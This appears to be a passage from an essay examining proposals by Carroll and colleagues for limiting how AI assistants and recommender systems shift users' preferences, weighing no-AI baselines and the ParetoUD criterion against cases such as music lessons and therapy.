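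The question is harder for a general assistant, because Alice might otherwise use no assistant, ask a friend or subscribe to a competitor's product. If the baseline is the competitor's product, each company can regard its own influence as harmless as long as its assistant influences people no more than the others do. If the baseline is a world without assistants, the estimate of what she would have wanted becomes less reliable the longer she has used one, and after twenty years there may be no fact to estimate. Carroll and colleagues reply that the idea remains useful for analysis, and that designers should be more careful about influence wherever they cannot define what doing nothing would mean. This is sensible advice, but it does not supply the numerical value that an objective requires.

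Even a well-defined baseline without AI shows only which changes the system caused, not which changes are the person's own. Without the assistant, Alice may give up on healthy food because of advertising and the price of vegetables. With it, she may relax her diet after the assistant shows her sound evidence that it is too strict and she thinks it over. The baseline classifies the first change as natural and the second as influence, though many people would say that the second is more truly hers.

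A defender can answer that the baseline only limits what a powerful system may do, and that people can object to a company steering Alice away from her unassisted future without thinking that future is good. This answer is strongest when the company profits from the change, as the owner of a recommender system does, and weaker when the person used the system in order to change in that way.

Teaching and therapy are the clearest examples. A music teacher whose pupil learns to love Bach has changed what the pupil wants for its own sake. The constrained objective forbids this. The natural-shifts objective permits the lessons but scores them by the preferences the pupil would have had without them, and she might then find Bach dull. ParetoUD allows the lessons only if the pupil who never had them would also prefer to have them. It would allow therapy for someone who wants to be rid of a fear,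 too, provided he would still approve after recovering. But the preferences of a depressed man who wants only to be left alone would rule out his treatment, as tired Diana's rule out the nudges.

Carroll and colleagues accept that designers must choose between this kind of caution and judging for themselves which influence is acceptable. If inaction is the only policy that passes ParetoUD, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system. That is a fair question about a new video service. For the depressed man, though, doing nothing also has a drawback, which the test never counts because his present preferences favour inaction.

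The researchers point out that the reward functions in their model score what the system does and cannot directly score a change from one state of mind to another, though people may have preferences about such changes. Alice could ask her assistant to help her come to enjoy vegetables, and comparison with no assistant would classify the result as influence even though she had asked for it. An objective that recorded what people want to become could treat her request differently from soothing she never asked for. Its designers would then have to decide what the system should do if she stopped wanting the change halfway through.
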